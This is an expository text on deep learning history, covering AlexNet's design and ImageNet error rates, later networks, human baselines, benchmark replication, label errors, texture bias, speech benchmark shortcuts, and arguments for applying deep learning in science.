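The third number in a filter's size is its depth. A first-layer filter covers the three colours, and a third-layer filter covers all 256 outputs of the second layer. After the first, second and fifth convolutions, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps. The convolutional layers hold only about 4% of the 60 million weights, but removing any one of them made the network worse. Removing a middle one lowered the accuracy of its first guess by about two percentage points.

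The team considered its choice of nonlinear function the most important novelty. It replaced the S-shaped curve with the rectified linear unit, f(x) = max(0, x), which passes positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The S-shaped curve can weaken error signals at every layer, and it is almost flat for large totals, so learning nearly stops there. The rectified unit has a slope of 1 for every positive total. On a set of small images, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with an S-shaped function. Full training runs took five to six days, so this speedup determined which experiments were possible.

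Graphics processors provided the rest of the speed because they carry out many small calculations at once, and convolution consists almost entirely of such calculations. Each of the team's two processors had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half the filters on each. The two halves exchanged results only at certain layers, which is why the second-layer filters have a depth of 48 rather than 96. The resulting network had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points lower than a one-processor version with half as many filters in most layers.

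The network had 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images, so overfitting was severe, and the team used two methods to reduce it. The first was to enlarge the training set. Cutting random 224 by 224 squares out of the 256 by 256 images and mirroring half of them gave 2,048 very similar versions of each image. The team also varied the colours slightly, since a change in lighting does not change what an object is. The second method, dropout, sets the output of each unit in the first two fully connected layers to zero with probability one half, at random for every training image. A unit then cannot depend on particular other units and has to learn something useful in many combinations. At test time the network uses all the units in these layers and halves their outputs. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

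Little of the basic design was new. Yann LeCun's 1998 document-reading network had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, and according to Understanding AI, his networks and AlexNet had few architectural differences apart from size. The Toronto team skipped the generative pretraining used in the first speech networks, although they expected it to help.

### Three error rates for AlexNet

The paper's abstract reports a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry, and many later accounts repeat both figures. The 15.3% came from several networks combined.

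| System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Average of five such networks | 16.4% |
| One network with an extra layer, pretrained on 15 million ImageNet images and fine-tuned on the contest's | 16.6% |
| Average of seven: the five above and two pretrained ones | 15.3% |
| Runner-up: average of several Fisher-vector classifiers | 26.2% |

The fair comparison is between the five-network average's error rate of 16.4% and the runner-up's 26.2%, since both systems averaged several models and used only the contest's training images. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore record 16.4% as the winning result and list 15.3% separately, as an entry that used outside data. The margin is too large to be due to chance. The 99.9% confidence intervals are 16.0 to 16.8% for the five networks and 25.7 to 26.7% for the runner-up. A single network made 31% fewer errors than the runner-up, five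 made 37% fewer, and seven, with outside data, made 42% fewer. The single network's improvement is close to the 32% reduction in errors that the first deep network achieved on Switchboard.

The team also ran a single network on the 2010 test and got an error rate of 17.0%, against 28.2% for that year's winner and 25.7% for the best result published since. The results on the 2010 and 2012 tests were similar, but the 2012 test is stronger evidence because its labels were hidden, whereas the organisers had released the 2010 labels and the team did most of its experiments on them.

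### How unusual the jump was

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates how many years of earlier progress AlexNet's improvement equaled. The winning error rate fell 2.4 points in a year, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, AlexNet lowered it by 9.4 points to 16.4%, nearly four years of progress at the previous rate. That put AlexNet about three years ahead of the earlier trend.

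But a fall from 50% to 49% is surely easier than a fall from 2% to 1%, so the raw error rate may be the wrong scale. If f is the scale, the calculation is

years ahead = [f(25.8) − f(16.4)] / [f(28.2) − f(25.8)] − 1.

The answer is about four years using the logarithm of the error and about six using its reciprocal. Repeating the calculation with the other two AlexNet error rates shows that the choice of result matters as much as the choice of scale.

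| AlexNet result | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, 18.2% | 2.2 years | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| Five networks, 16.4% | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| Seven networks, 15.3% | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | 7.1 years |

None of these estimates reaches ten years, the threshold AI Impacts set for investigating sudden jumps. The estimates are fragile because the earlier trend consists of only two contests, and the tests changed between years. The organisers replaced 321 categories in 2011 and swapped another 90 for dog breeds in 2012. The best older method had a slightly higher error rate in 2012 (26.2%) than in 2011 (25.8%), which might mean that hand-designed features had stopped improving or that the dog breeds had made the test harder. If the features had stopped improving, AlexNet was further ahead than any estimate in the table.

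### Earlier wins on graphics processors

Convolutional networks running on graphics processors had won image contests before AlexNet. Researchers had run such networks on graphics processors by 2006, and in 2011 Dan Cireşan, working in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, built a much faster version. Between May 2011 and September 2012 the group won four contests with networks of this kind. The tasks were to read handwritten Chinese characters, recognise traffic signs, trace the membranes of nerve cells in electron microscope images, and find dividing cells in breast cancer tissue. The AlexNet paper cites Cireşan's work and describes its network's split across two processors as similar to his design, except that his columns of layers were independent.

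Before October 2012, deep networks had already beaten other methods on several narrower image tasks, two of them medical or biological. These wins weaken the idea that deep networks suddenly began to work on images that month. AlexNet extended their success to ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories, a task for which many researchers had expected hand-designed features to remain necessary.

### From eight layers to 152

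Other teams switched to convolutional networks almost at once. In 2013, 24 teams entered, more than in the previous three years together, and the vast majority used them. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that the 2012 result also changed how researchers compared methods, giving more weight to tests with plentiful data and computing power, where deep networks do best.

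| Year | Winner | Layers with weights | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 8 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | several networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 22 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | up to 152 | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | several networks | 2.25% |

Much of the gain came with deeper networks. VGG, an Oxford network that came a close second in 2014 with a 7.3% error rate, had up to 19 layers and used small 3 by 3 filters. Two such layers in a row cover the same area as one 5 by 5 filter but need 18 weights instead of 25, and they add a second nonlinear step. Google's GoogLeNet placed filters of several sizes side by side and used 1 by 1 filters to reduce the number of channels before the larger convolutions. For example, a 3 by 3 convolution with 256 inputs and 256 outputs needs about 590,000 weights, but if a 1 by 1 layer first reduces the inputs to 64, the two steps together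 need about 164,000.

Adding layers alone eventually stopped improving accuracy. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, and the deeper network's first guess was wrong more often, 28.5% of the time against 27.9%. It also did worse on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. In principle the deeper network could have copied the shallower one and let the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

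Their ResNet, the design that IBM later borrowed for speech, makes it easy to find. Where a plain block of layers turns its input x into some F(x), a residual block also adds x through its shortcut, so the output is

y = F(x) + x.

If a block's best output is simply its input x, a block with a shortcut only has to push its weights towards zero, whereas a plain block would have to learn to reproduce x exactly. The shortcut also helps the error signal travel back through the network. The slope of y with respect to x is F′(x) + 1, so some of the signal gets through even where F′(x) is close to zero. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's first-guess error was 25.0% and the 18-layer network's was 27.9%, so the deeper network was again more accurate. Because the networks in this controlled comparison differed in little besides the shortcuts, it is better evidence about causes than the yearly list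 of winners.

The 3.57% error in 2015 again came from averaging the predictions of several networks, this time six residual networks. The best single network, with 152 layers, had an error of about 4.5%. SENet, which won in 2017, added small modules that strengthen or weaken each feature map according to the content of the whole image. The organisers then stopped running the contest and passed it to Kaggle, a website for data science competitions.

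### The human figure

Before ResNet appeared in 2015, Microsoft had already announced an error below that of a trained human. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports a top-5 error of 4.94% for a combination of six networks without shortcuts, against 5.1% for the human. The best single network did worse than the human, with an error of about 5.7%. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which gives the human error as about 5%, nevertheless says that ResNet was the first to beat it.

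The 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the 1,000 labels, each with 13 example pictures, and a person picked five labels. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they did not know which labels existed, so two members of the project practised first. Karpathy labelled 500 images for practice and then 1,500 test images, at about a minute each, and had an error of 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The other practised on 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Karpathy notes on his website that the job took a lot of learning about dog breeds.

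Human error on ImageNet more than doubled from one annotator to the other, much as human error in speech transcription varied by several points with how carefully the transcribers worked. The better annotator's error of 5.1% was measured on 1,500 images, so it is compatible with a true rate of roughly 4 to 6.2%. Microsoft's lead of 0.16 points is well within that margin of error. ResNet's 3.57% is below the range, but the comparison is still with only one person.

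Karpathy and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes. Of Karpathy's roughly 76 errors, 28 were confusions between similar species or breeds, 18 occurred because he did not realise the right label was on the list, and 4 occurred because the 13 examples were too few. About two thirds of the human error therefore reflects how well one person had learned an odd list of labels. Only 7 of GoogLeNet's 102 errors were confusions between similar species, but 22 involved small or thin objects, 13 involved photographs with colour filters, and 6 involved drawings, toys or other abstract versions. None of Karpathy's errors came from an object being small or thin.

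People also make different mistakes from one another. On the 204 images that both annotators labelled, they were both wrong on 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%. This comparison favours the humans, who have up to ten guesses between them to GoogLeNet's five, but it shows that one annotator's score is a poor measure of human ability. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* cautions that its result does not mean that machines see better than people in general. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that by 2015 the best networks could assign these 1,000 labels more accurately than a practised person with a minute per picture.

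### After the contest

Researchers who still test on ImageNet mostly report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the system's first guess is correct. AlexNet scored 62.5% on the 2010 test. In 2022 and 2023, the best published networks reached about 91% on the 2012 images after training on billions of images from outside ImageNet, and accuracy has risen little since. Some of the remaining errors are due to faulty labels, and networks with high scores may be less accurate on new photographs.

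In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) treat ImageNet as a saturated test and trace the benchmarks that followed. COCO, which appeared in 2014, has fewer categories than ImageNet, but people outlined 2.5 million separate objects in its more than 328,000 images, so a system has to find each object as well as name it. In visual question answering, a system answers a written question about a picture. MMMU, a current test for models that handle both text and images, uses college-level questions with charts, diagrams and photographs.

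Models are nearing the maximum scores on these newer tests too, and Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj name Google's Gemini 3 Pro as one of them. The newer tests are also harder to keep out of training data. ImageNet's organisers could keep 100,000 labels private on a server, but developers now train models on much of the public web, which may include the exam questions and textbooks that the tests draw on. Auditors can only search for overlaps after training. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj favour tests that keep changing, with new questions written after a model's training has ended.

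## Experiments on what caused the gains and whether they hold

The deep networks of 2009 to 2012 had more layers, more weights and often more training data than the older systems. Researchers found out which of these differences mattered by changing one at a time. They also collected new test data to see whether the gains were real.

### Depth

Yu and colleagues trained networks with one to nine hidden layers of 2,048 units on the same 309 hours of telephone speech. Deeper networks also have more weights, so they trained networks with a single, wider hidden layer to match the deeper networks' total number of weights.

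| Hidden layers | Word error rate, Switchboard | One wide layer with as many weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2% | |
| 2 | 20.4% | |
| 3 | 18.4% | |
| 4 | 17.8% | |
| 5 | 17.2% | 22.5% |
| 7 | 17.1% | 22.6% |
| 9 | 17.0% | |

The network with one hidden layer had a slightly higher error rate than the Gaussian system's 23.6%. Widening that layer to about 16,000 units only lowered the error to 22.1%. So most of the gain came from stacking layers, and nearly all of that from the first five.

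In *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Maas, Qi and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison with about 2,100 hours of speech. Networks with 36 million weights and one, three, five and seven hidden layers had error rates of 21.0%, 17.0%, 16.2% and 16.3%. The seven-layer networks also classified their own training data slightly less accurately than the five-layer ones, as happened with plain 34-layer image networks before ResNet. Maas and colleagues conclude that total size mattered more than depth, but their figures support this only for networks that already have about three layers. Going from one layer to three cut the error by 4 percentage points, while giving a five-layer network eleven times as many weights cut it by 1.2.

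Yu and colleagues think that depth helps because it removes irrelevant variation. They calculated that a small change in the input shrinks, on average, at every layer. A test with real speakers also supports this explanation. Recognisers often stretch or compress the frequency axis to allow for the length of a speaker's vocal tract. This correction removed 9% of the Gaussian system's errors and 7% of the one-layer network's, but only 2% of the seven-layer network's, which had apparently learned to make much of the correction itself. The comparison on unadapted speech therefore slightly overstates the deep network's advantage. With full speaker adaptation for both systems, the error rate was 20.4% for the Gaussian system and 16.4% for the deep network, so the network removed 20% of the Gaussian system's errors instead of 28%.

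*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports the nearest equivalent test for images. Removing a middle layer from AlexNet lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points. The test had no matched control like Yu's wide networks, but each middle layer holds only 1 to 2% of the network's weights, so the loss of weights is unlikely to explain the drop.

Maas and colleagues also tested whether convolution helps because of the structure of sound. A convolutional network that took frequency-band energies had an error of 15.8% on Switchboard, against 16.5% for an ordinary network of the same size. When they shuffled the order of the inputs in time and frequency, so that related values were no longer next to each other, the convolutional network's error rose to 17.2%. But the ordinary network had the lowest error, 14.9%, when it received features that engineers had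 already adapted to each speaker. So in 2014, expert processing of the input still helped deep networks in speech.

### Pretraining and the amount of data

Researchers at first credited much of the improvement in speech recognition to generative pretraining, but later groups started from random weights and got nearly identical results. Maas and colleagues describe the new recognisers as close relatives of the neural networks speech researchers built around 1990, with more computing power, more training speech, better training procedures and typically 10 to 100 times as many weights. AlexNet's success without pretraining is consistent with this account. Labelled data were plentiful in both cases, so these results don't show what pretraining does when labels are scarce.

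More training speech let engineers use larger networks. Maas and colleagues found that with 300 hours of speech, enlarging the network soon led to overfitting. With 2,100 hours, enlarging it from 36 million to 400 million weights lowered the average error on Switchboard and CallHome from 20.6% to 19.1%, though each enlargement helped less than the one before.

The benefit of more training data for a network of fixed size seems to depend on the test. At about 36 million weights, seven times as much speech lowered the error on CallHome from 27.4% to 24.7%, but the error on Switchboard rose from 14.9% to 16.2%. The Gaussian system likewise improved a lot on CallHome but not on Switchboard. Most of the added speech came from another collection with less careful transcripts, so it made the training data more varied but less like the Switchboard test. The two sets of recognisers may also have differed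 in other ways.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

A higher benchmark score may mean only that researchers have adapted to one particular test, or it may mean that systems do better on any new data of the same kind. Even in the second case, they may not do better on data of a different kind. To find out which explanation applied to ImageNet, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

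Researchers collected 10,000 new images to match the public 50,000-image tuning set, which most of the field had by then used to develop and test models. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and asked Mechanical Turk workers the same kind of question in the same format. They then ran existing networks on the new images.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy, original images | Top-1 accuracy, new images | Rank, original → new |
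|---|---|---|---|
| Best network on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| VGG, 19 layers | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 → 65 |

When Recht and colleagues tested the models on new images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss of about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, and AlexNet led Fisher vectors by 21 points on the old images and 20 on the new, so the advance of 2012 was not an artefact of one set of photographs. The true lead was smaller on both sets, because Recht and colleagues wrote their own Fisher vector program, which fell well short of the accuracy published in 2012.

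Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's errors on the two sets into three parts:

old error − new error = (old error − true error on the old kind of image) + (true error on the old kind − true error on the new kind) + (true error on the new kind − new error).

The last part is sampling luck, and with 10,000 images it is at most about one point. The first part measures how far researchers had fitted their models to the old test by reusing it. If this were the main cause, later models should have lost more, because their designers had more scores to learn from. The opposite happened. Across all the models, accuracy on the new images was close to

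new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so a model that led another by 80% to 60% on the old images would lead by about 69% to 46% on the new ones. Reusing the test set had done far less harm than the worst-case mathematics allows. The experiment cannot exclude a loss of the same size for every model, which would leave the ranking intact.

That left the middle part, a difference between the images. Recht and colleagues looked at each photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object, and built three versions of the test.

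| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source, but accuracy varied by 14 points between them, about as much as it varied among all the tested convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

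The original images had an average selection frequency of 71%, so the matched version should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. With only about ten workers per image, the measured frequency depends partly on chance. If 80% of the photographs in a raw pool are doubtful ones that half of all workers would select, and 20% are clear ones that nine in ten would select, then the images that exactly seven of ten workers selected have a true average of about 54%. In a cleaner pool with the proportions reversed, the true average is about 76%. Images from the two pools can therefore have the same measured frequency even though those from the raw pool are less clear on average. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (give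 or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Part of the remainder may come from photographs that show several objects, since the two sets contain different proportions of them. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024) repeats this suggestion from earlier work. If the correction is right, networks do nearly as well on new photographs as on equally clear old ones. They are still sensitive to clarity, however. On CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark that Recht and colleagues rebuilt in the same way, the images that were hardest for the networks were not significantly harder for people.

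The ranking is stable for models that differ by several points, but small leads at the top are less dependable. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards that average scores over many tasks. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the one with the better average failed at least one of three simple checks: its lead was negligible beside the variation between tasks, it won on 60% of the tasks or fewer, or removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer reversed the result.

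### Wrong labels

In their own check in 2009, ImageNet's builders found 99.7% of the labels correct. Later audits have found many more errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the tuning set from scratch with seven trained annotators, who worked through groups of related categories and consulted a database of expert-verified wildlife photographs. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 categories. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, a similar-looking snake, and they traced the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

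If 12% of the original labels are wrong, a system that always gave a correct label would score only about 88% against them. The best published networks score about 91%, so they must be reproducing some of the mistakes. They could have learned these mistakes from the training images, whose labels came from the same process of web search and voting. The new labels also raise the scores of general-purpose models that handle both text and images by 5 to 6%, but raise those of networks trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2%. One would expect this difference if the networks trained on ImageNet had learned the quirks of the old labels.

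The 12% is uncertain. The annotators were not experts on snakes or dogs, and they saw image models' suggestions as they worked. They also revised some category definitions, so some "errors" are disagreements about what a name covers. The new scoring accepts any valid label, which raises every model's accuracy a little.

Harder tests can contain more wrong labels. Some researchers build them from images that existing models get wrong, which can include images that the models classified correctly but that were mislabeled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the 10,980 images in *ImageNet-Hard*, half of which come from ImageNet, have a wrong label, three times the rate Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet as a whole.

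### Speech models tuned to their tests

Errors in a speech benchmark's official transcripts can be used to measure directly how much models are tuned to it, because a system that only writes down what it hears should not reproduce them. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 11 openly available models in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, using VoxPopuli, a widely used test made from recordings of the European Parliament.

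To find mistakes in the transcripts, the researchers took four accurate models and flagged the places where all four disagreed with the transcript in the same way. When testing one of the four, they used only the other three to flag mistakes. This gave 1,113 errors, about 3% of the words, and 93% of these errors also appeared in a set of human corrections. The six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli, 5.4 to 5.8%, reproduced 18 to 30% of the mistakes. Every model with an error rate of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%.

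A model that copies the reference transcript's mistakes lowers its measured error. If the transcript is wrong on 3% of words, a model that reproduces a quarter of the mistakes gains about 0.75 percentage points, and one that reproduces a tenth gains 0.3. That 0.45-point difference is a large part of the leading group's advantage, which is 0.7 points or more. By this rough estimate, a close ranking may reflect little difference in transcription quality.

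Speakers in the European Parliament often begin with "thank you, Mr President", which the official transcripts leave out. The high-scoring models tend to leave it out too. Several of them transcribed the phrase when Lebryk and colleagues cut the recording to a few moments around it, so they can detect it. The sound of the rest of the recording seems to trigger the omission. When a synthetic voice copied from a speaker in the test set read the same words, the models made similar mistakes, but with a generic voice many made far fewer. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a test clip nearly eliminated the behaviour in five models. Adding a VoxPopuli clip to synthetic speech in the voices of new parliamentary speakers, recorded in June 2026, raised the rate of copied mistakes by 4 to 10 percentage points.

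The models have therefore learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to what the model is meant to detect. Here the models use the acoustic character of the benchmark to predict the transcriber's habits. This does not seem to harm their transcription of other speech, but it inflates their scores. It is unclear how the shortcut arises. In the most common public version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the models copied no more mistakes for those speakers than for the others. Developers may also have kept whichever versions of their models scored best. The researchers work for Hume AI, which has an interest in showing that public rankings are misleading, but their method is public and the match with human corrections supports it.

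### Texture, shape and distribution shift

The same networks can do much worse when new data differ from the kind they were trained on. Yu and colleagues trained a speech network only on clean speech, and it had an average error of 30.6% on a test that included street, car and restaurant noise and other distortions. The same design had an error of 13.4% when trained on recordings with the same types of noise as the test.

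An image network can fail in this way because it has learned to depend on details that happen to be sufficient in its training photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and showed them to people and to networks trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% of AlexNet's, 31.2% of GoogLeNet's, 22.1% of a 50-layer ResNet's and 17.2% of VGG's.

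They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes but made the textures uninformative. A ResNet trained on ordinary ImageNet had a top-5 accuracy of 92.9% on ordinary images and 16.4% on the repainted ones. One trained on the repainted images reached 79.0% on those and 82.6% on ordinary images. When its answers on the mixed pictures matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came from the training data rather than the network's design. Classifying ImageNet pictures requires little knowledge of whole shapes. A modified ResNet that could only combine evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, ignoring their arrangement, still had a top-5 accuracy of 86.4% on ordinary ImageNet, higher than a single AlexNet's.

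Texture is partly a legitimate cue, because elephants do have elephant skin. Later work questions whether texture is the right name for what the networks use. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Many of the mixed pictures are also hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 labels, they identified the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%.

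In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) used ordinary photographs instead of mixed pictures. They removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Smoothing removed texture. Cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces broke up the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also broke up the shapes of parts.

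| Share of original accuracy kept | Texture removed | Overall shape broken | Shapes of parts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet, 50 layers, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| Same ResNet, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95% | 96% | 76% |

This evidence suggests that the older networks depended mostly on the shapes of small parts. The exact percentages should be treated with caution, because Burgert and colleagues chose most of the photographs from those that a 50-layer ResNet had classified most confidently, and because shuffling adds artificial edges. But both experiments found that networks trained in the basic way on ImageNet depended on local detail much more than people do.

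Newer models are generally closer to people. With the modern training recipe, the same ResNet kept more than twice as much when the parts were broken up, and CLIP nearly matched the human figures. But some efficient networks designed for small devices still kept less than a quarter. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found a similar effect of language on a smaller version of ImageNet, where networks that also learned from text relied less on texture and more on shape.

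Burgert and colleagues also trained the same ResNet design from scratch on medical and satellite images. The medical networks generally lost most when colour was removed, which makes sense for images of stained tissue and skin. The satellite networks relied much more on texture than those trained on photographs, since fields and housing estates look like patterns from above. A network pretrained on photographs may therefore rely on features that do not suit the new images, and fine-tuning has to change this.

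## What scientists were told to expect, and how widely they adopted the methods

Scientists in other fields began using deep learning years before most of the experiments on shortcuts, wrong labels and distribution shift. Early on, they had a few striking results and some arguments for why such results should carry over to their own work.

### The news in November 2012

In November 2012, a front-page New York Times article, *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012), reported "startling gains" in computer vision, speech recognition and the search for new drug molecules.

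The evidence was uneven across the three fields. In speech, Richard Rashid, the head of Microsoft's research division, had just given a lecture in China while a program transcribed his words, translated them into Mandarin and spoke the translation in a simulation of his voice. He said the new recogniser made 30% fewer errors than earlier ones. In vision, a Swiss network had identified 99.46% of a set of German traffic signs, against 99.22% for the best of 32 people. A Google network had reached 15.8% accuracy on 14 million pictures of 20,000 kinds of object, 70% better than the previous best. In drug discovery, the only evidence was a contest run by Merck, which Hinton's students had won without specific knowledge of how molecules bind to their targets.

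Markoff also warned readers about earlier misplaced enthusiasm. In the 1960s some computer scientists thought a workable artificial intelligence was ten years away, and in the 1980s a wave of start-ups collapsed. But his article ended with Hinton, who said the approach "scales beautifully" and needed only to get bigger and faster. Hinton's forecast did not depend on the subject matter, so a chemist or an astronomer could apply it to their own data.

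### From speech and images to science in general

By 2015 LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal had turned this enthusiasm into a general argument:

1. Older systems needed experts to design their features, which took a great deal of work and knowledge of the subject.
2. Deep networks learn their features from the data, and the learning procedure is general-purpose.
3. The procedure is very good at finding intricate structure in high-dimensional data, meaning data with many measurements per example.
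4. It is therefore applicable to many areas of science, business and government.

They also predicted that deep learning would keep improving as computers and datasets grew, because it needs so little engineering by hand. As evidence they cited its records in speech and image recognition, and its results on drug molecules, particle accelerator data, the wiring of brain circuits and mutations in the parts of DNA that do not code for proteins.

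The premise that networks can learn useful features from data is mostly right, since AlexNet and the first speech networks both did well with less hand-designed processing. But as late as 2014, speech networks still did best on features that engineers had adapted to each speaker.

Backpropagation is general-purpose in that it adjusts weights the same way whatever the data, but the networks themselves are less general. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton explained that convolution suits sound and images because neighbouring values are related and the same pattern can appear anywhere. Convolution lost its advantage when Maas and colleagues shuffled the inputs of their speech network. A table of blood test results is like the shuffled input because the order of its columns is arbitrary.

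The weakest step in the argument is from "finds structure in high-dimensional data" to "works in science". A study that measures 20,000 genes in 200 patients, for example, produces high-dimensional data, but a large network could fit accidental patterns in so few cases. AlexNet had more than 700 labelled photographs for every category. The argument therefore depends on a further premise, that scientific data resemble speech and photographs in both structure and quantity. The scientific results could have supported this premise, but they were a selection of successes, so they show that deep learning can work outside speech and vision but not how often it does.

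### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew a broader rule from the history of AI. Researchers tend to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from general methods that take advantage of cheaper computing. Sutton thinks two such methods, search and learning, can keep scaling as computing power increases.

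He gives four cases. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning relied on such knowledge even less. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed image features such as SIFT.

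The early speech results fit this pattern, since Microsoft's first neural network matched a vocal tract model that had taken years to develop. But in all four cases, examples were plentiful or could be generated by computer. A Go program can generate as many games as its computers have time for, and people produce photographs and recordings in huge numbers. A biologist who needs months of laboratory work to determine one protein's structure cannot get more examples by buying faster computers.

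Sutton's rule also allows some built-in knowledge. He says that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", which are themselves facts about images. And his claim is about periods longer than a typical research project. A scientist with 300 samples and a three-year grant may do better with a method that uses everything already known about the problem, even if Sutton is right about the next 20 years.

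### An "ImageNet moment"

In 2018 Sebastian Ruder announced in The Gradient article *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* that his field, natural language processing (NLP), had reached the turning point that computer vision had reached in 2012. Until then, language systems had started from pretrained word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The vectors filled only the first layer of a network, and the other layers had to learn from scratch. Three new systems pretrained all their layers by predicting words in ordinary text. One of them improved on the best previous results by 10 to 20% on several widely used tests.

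Ruder was comparing this with the reuse of ImageNet weights more than with AlexNet's victory in the contest. He argued that another field can have such a moment only if it has a dataset with millions of examples that is representative of the field's problems. Text meets both conditions with almost no labeling work, because the next word in a sentence serves as the label. His forecast that pretrained language models would replace word vectors came true, and today's chatbots developed from those models.

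Few sciences have data that comes already labelled. Ruder also cautioned that researchers did not understand well why ImageNet weights transferred to other tasks, and that some language benchmarks contained shortcuts. One benchmark tests whether a program can tell if a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, but a program that saw only the sentence being judged could still answer about 67% of the questions correctly.

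### Doubts from scientists and critics

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory wrote in O'Reilly's *A look at deep learning for science* that there was no reason, in advance, to believe scientific datasets would be comparable to ImageNet in complexity. They then described their own trials.

| Task | Training data | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling the appearance of galaxies | 43,444 images | Better fit on 97.2% of new galaxies | The usual Gaussian model |
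| Recognising cyclones and atmospheric rivers in climate simulations | 5,000–10,000 image patches | 90–99% accuracy | None given |
| Telling two theories of dark energy apart from simulated maps of matter | 5,000 maps | 80% accuracy | Guessing would give 50% |
| Decoding speech from brain recordings | About 2,000 examples per person | Up to 39% accuracy with 57 categories | Older decoding methods, which did worse |
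| Finding signs of new physics in particle collisions | Simulated detector images | Better selection of events | Simple rules applied to processed data |

These results are promising, but the comparisons are mostly weak. Two of the five are not compared with an older method, and the collision network is compared only with simple rules. The brain recordings are the most interesting case because the dataset was so small. The best networks for that task had only one or two hidden layers. The researchers trained hundreds of networks to find good settings, so part of the score may be luck unless they kept a separate test set.

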